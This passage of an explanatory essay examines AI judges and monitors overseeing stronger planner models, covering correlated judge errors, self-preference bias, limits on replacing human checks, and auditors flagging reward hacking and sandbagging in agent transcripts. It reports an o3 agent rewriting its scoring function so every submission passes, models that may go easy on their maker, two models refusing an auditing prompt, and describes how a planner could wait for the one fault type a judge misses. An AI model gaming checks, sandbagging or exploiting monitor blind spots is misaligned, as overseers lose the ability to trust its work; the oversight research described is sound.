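The success rate at equal ability also matters for the ladder described earlier, in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, because the smaller the steps, the closer each judge is to judging an equal. Engels and colleagues multiply together the judges' chances of success at each step to find how many steps work best.

Suppose the judge wins 91 per cent of the time against an equally capable planner, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. The final planner is 400 points more capable than the first judge.

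| Number of steps | Judge's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |

Two steps succeed more often than one, but a third lowers the success rate because it adds another chance to fail. If the judge has only an even chance of succeeding at equal ability, the ladder doesn't help, because one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent.

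Engels and colleagues calculate success rates below 52 per cent for their own games when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first judge. These rates are extrapolated, because their 14 models spanned only 274 points. The calculation also treats one game as the only test of each step, whereas a developer could use several kinds of check. The extra checks would help most if they failed on different things.

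### Two judges that miss the same faults

Suppose two judges each miss 1 per cent of bad contracts. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one bad contract in 10,000. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss one in 100, and the company gains nothing from the second judge.

Most pairs of judges will be somewhere in between. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If each model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of the questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, their similarity is

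$$\kappa=\frac{0.91-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.5.$$

A value of 0 means that the models' mistakes overlap only by chance, and 1 means that they overlap completely. For two judges that each miss a share $e$ of bad contracts, it follows that both miss the same one with probability

$$e^2+\kappa e(1-e).$$

With $e$ at 1 per cent, a similarity of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of about 0.5 per cent. A similarity of 0.1 gives 0.11 per cent, which is still eleven times the rate for independent judges. At that similarity, the second judge catches about nine in ten of the bad contracts that the first one misses, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to catch 99 in 100.

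Goel and colleagues extended the measure to include which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is a problem for using an equally capable judge. A weaker judge would make more mistakes but might share fewer of them with the planner.

These figures are averages over benchmark questions, and a planner's contracts aren't a random sample. If the planner keeps revising a contract until two judges approve it, the final version is more likely to be one that both misjudge. The judges' errors could overlap much more on those contracts than the average suggests.

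Differences between models can help in training too. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the stronger model in each pair on labels from the weaker one. The stronger models improved more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, which suggests that they were learning something new.

### Overrating familiar answers

Earlier research found that language models rate their own answers more highly than other models' answers, so leaderboards that use an AI judge often leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether leaving it out is enough to prevent bias. They had nine judges, who weren't given the correct answers, mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions.

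One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent. The two formats aren't quite comparable, but the judge seems to have overrated both models and rated the weaker one higher.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models tend to be more like a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. The effect was generally stronger for the smaller judges.

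Shared mistakes could explain this without any favouritism. A judge that would make the same mistake as the planner will mark the wrong answer as correct whoever wrote it, and similar models make more of the same mistakes. Hiding the author's name might help with the loyalty that models showed in the peer-preservation tests, but it wouldn't stop a judge from making the same mistake as the planner about a supplier.

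More recently, *How good are slop-vestigators?* tested whether models go easy on the company that made them. AI models received wiki content and site records from an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, but not the agents' own transcripts. Each model had between 10 minutes and two hours to write a report on what had happened and why. OpenAI's models often suspected an agent swarm, but were less likely than other models to trace it to an internal deployment.

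OpenAI's models may have been protecting their maker, but they were also less likely to name Anthropic when the testers altered the records to point to it. They may instead be reluctant to blame any developer, or worse at this part of an investigation. GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes, whereas the weak monitors in *Monitoring Monitorability* improved with more computing time.

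### How much human checking a judge can save

A company can correct for its judge's bias if people check some of the same work. Suppose it wants to know what share of the planner's contracts are sound. The judge assesses 100,000 of them, and lawyers assess 500 of the same ones. The company can compare the two sets of verdicts on those 500 to estimate how far the judge's average is from the truth, then adjust the result for all 100,000.

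Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labour this can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, the judge can make each human assessment worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

assessments. They prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the planner's contracts are sound. So the judge can at best halve the number of contracts that lawyers have to assess, however many it assesses itself.

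For example, suppose the planner gets 10 of 1,000 contracts wrong, and the judge also misjudges 10. At best, the judge flags all 10 bad contracts and 10 good ones. Its approvals are then completely reliable, but a flagged contract is as likely to be good as bad, so an objection doesn't show whether the planner or the judge is wrong. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.495, which makes each human assessment worth 1.98.

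If a more accurate judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the planner's mistakes, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could make each human assessment worth up to 20. This could happen if judging is much easier than planning, as it may be for some contracts, but the theorem applies when the two are about equally hard.

Dorner and colleagues tested their result with a multiple-choice benchmark and a set of chatbot comparisons. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, unless leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the saving somewhat, but it was still below two for the strongest models.

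Without human checks, an AI judge can also misrank models that are better than itself. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. The best of them disagrees with the judge most often, so the judge gives it the lowest mark. In practice the effect is less extreme, but when Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models, it ranked them badly out of order despite an accuracy of 79 per cent.

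The theorem limits how well a company can estimate an average, but a judge may still be good at finding individual problems. In the example with 1,000 contracts, lawyers could find all 10 bad ones by reading only the 20 that the judge flagged. But reading only those 20 wouldn't show whether the judge had missed any, so the company would need other evidence for that.

### Reading agents' records for misbehaviour

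Hall and Thompson measured this kind of flagging in October 2026. They used METR's collection of transcripts of AI agents attempting its benchmark tasks, some of which human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. Five models acted as auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused when given METR's original prompt. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have persuaded them, but kept the prompt to compare their results with METR's.

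The auditors looked for *reward hacking*, which means cheating on a task to get a good score, and *sandbagging*, which means hiding an ability by doing badly on purpose. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that measured its performance so that every submission would pass, and all the auditors recognised this as cheating.

With false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. The sandbagging cases were mostly synthetic. METR's researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task, then edited those instructions out of its written reasoning. The 80 per cent figure may not apply to a model that does badly on purpose without being told to, because it might leave different traces.

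Some of the auditors were also much newer than the agents whose work they read. Their results are useful to a company that audits old records with its latest model, but they don't measure how well a model judges an equally capable one. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the purchasing company's agents work through 10,000 sessions a month, and 10 of them contain misbehaviour. An auditor that catches 80 per cent will flag 8 of those sessions. It will also flag about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 63 is real. If each alarm takes a person half an hour to investigate, the company would need more than 250 hours a month to find eight cases, and would still miss the other two. For half of the alarms to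 be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08 per cent.

The company could have a second AI auditor recheck every alarm. If this auditor has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it will dismiss all but about 25 of the false alarms, along with one or two of the eight real cases. If it makes the same mistakes as the first auditor, it will confirm all 500. Shared errors therefore matter for false alarms as well as for missed faults.

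Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't yet suited to catching nearly every case of misbehaviour, but can be extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Dorner's formula suggests that their usefulness for this depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose an auditor catches 80 per cent of cases and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless sessions. If a fifth of all sessions contain misbehaviour, each human check made with the auditor's help is worth about 2.3 made without it. If only one session in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, each is worth only about 1.01, because nearly all the flags are false alarms.

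When misbehaviour is rare, the company can't reliably replace human checks by subtracting the estimated 5 per cent false-alarm rate from the share of sessions that the auditor flags. If the true rate is 5.1 per cent, the company will conclude that about one session in 750 contains misbehaviour even when none does. That error hardly matters when misbehaviour is common, but it can hide the difference between no serious incidents and several a month.

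### Tests without a planner that waits

Most of these experiments involve short tasks, and none has a planner known to pursue long-term aims of its own. The models in Goel's experiment answer one question at a time, and Engels's Houdinis try to get past the judge because a prompt tells them to. Models can also hack rewards without being told to, but usually to score well on the task at hand. The experiments include almost no cases that unfold over months, like the purchasing planner's gradual move towards a single supplier.

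A planner with lasting aims could choose when to misbehave. Suppose a judge catches every bad contract of four kinds but misses every one of a fifth kind. If all five kinds are equally common in the test, the judge will catch 80 per cent. A planner that has learned which kind the judge misses can wait for a chance to write a bad contract of that kind, and the judge will then catch nothing. A judge that missed a random fifth of the bad contracts would be much more useful, but it would get the same test score.

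Even without such a planner, researchers can struggle to determine the correct verdict. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that it is very difficult to tell for certain from an agent's outputs whether it did what a monitor is supposed to detect. Researchers often use rules of thumb instead, which lead to labelling errors. If 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour and researchers wrongly label 10 harmless ones as misbehaviour too, a perfect monitor will seem to miss about 9 per cent of cases. If they overlook misbehaviour that the monitor also overlooks, the monitor will seem more accurate than it is.

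A judge's success also depends on the evidence it can read, and this can change as planners improve. *Monitoring Monitorability* found leading models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". The researchers improved monitorability by asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies. A purchasing company could similarly have the judge question the planner about an odd clause before approving a contract.

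UK AISI has been tracking whether models remain this easy to monitor. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to weaken unless developers acted. Experts disagreed about several of the causes, including whether AI systems that reason without writing their thoughts down will become dominant. They also disagreed about whether staged opportunities to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, which matters for many of the tests developers use on their judges. Many thought developers could train models to be easier to oversee, though most methods were at an early stage.

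In a December follow-up, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. These properties broadly determine how much an observer can learn from an agent's actions and written reasoning. They also cite an incident during UK AISI's own testing as evidence that agents don't always behave as intended.

An equally capable judge doesn't necessarily make up for this. The purchasing company could upgrade its judge whenever it upgraded its planner, and the judge might still catch fewer bad contracts if each new planner's records showed less about what it was doing. The company would have to retest the judge with every new planner, using the records the judge would actually see.
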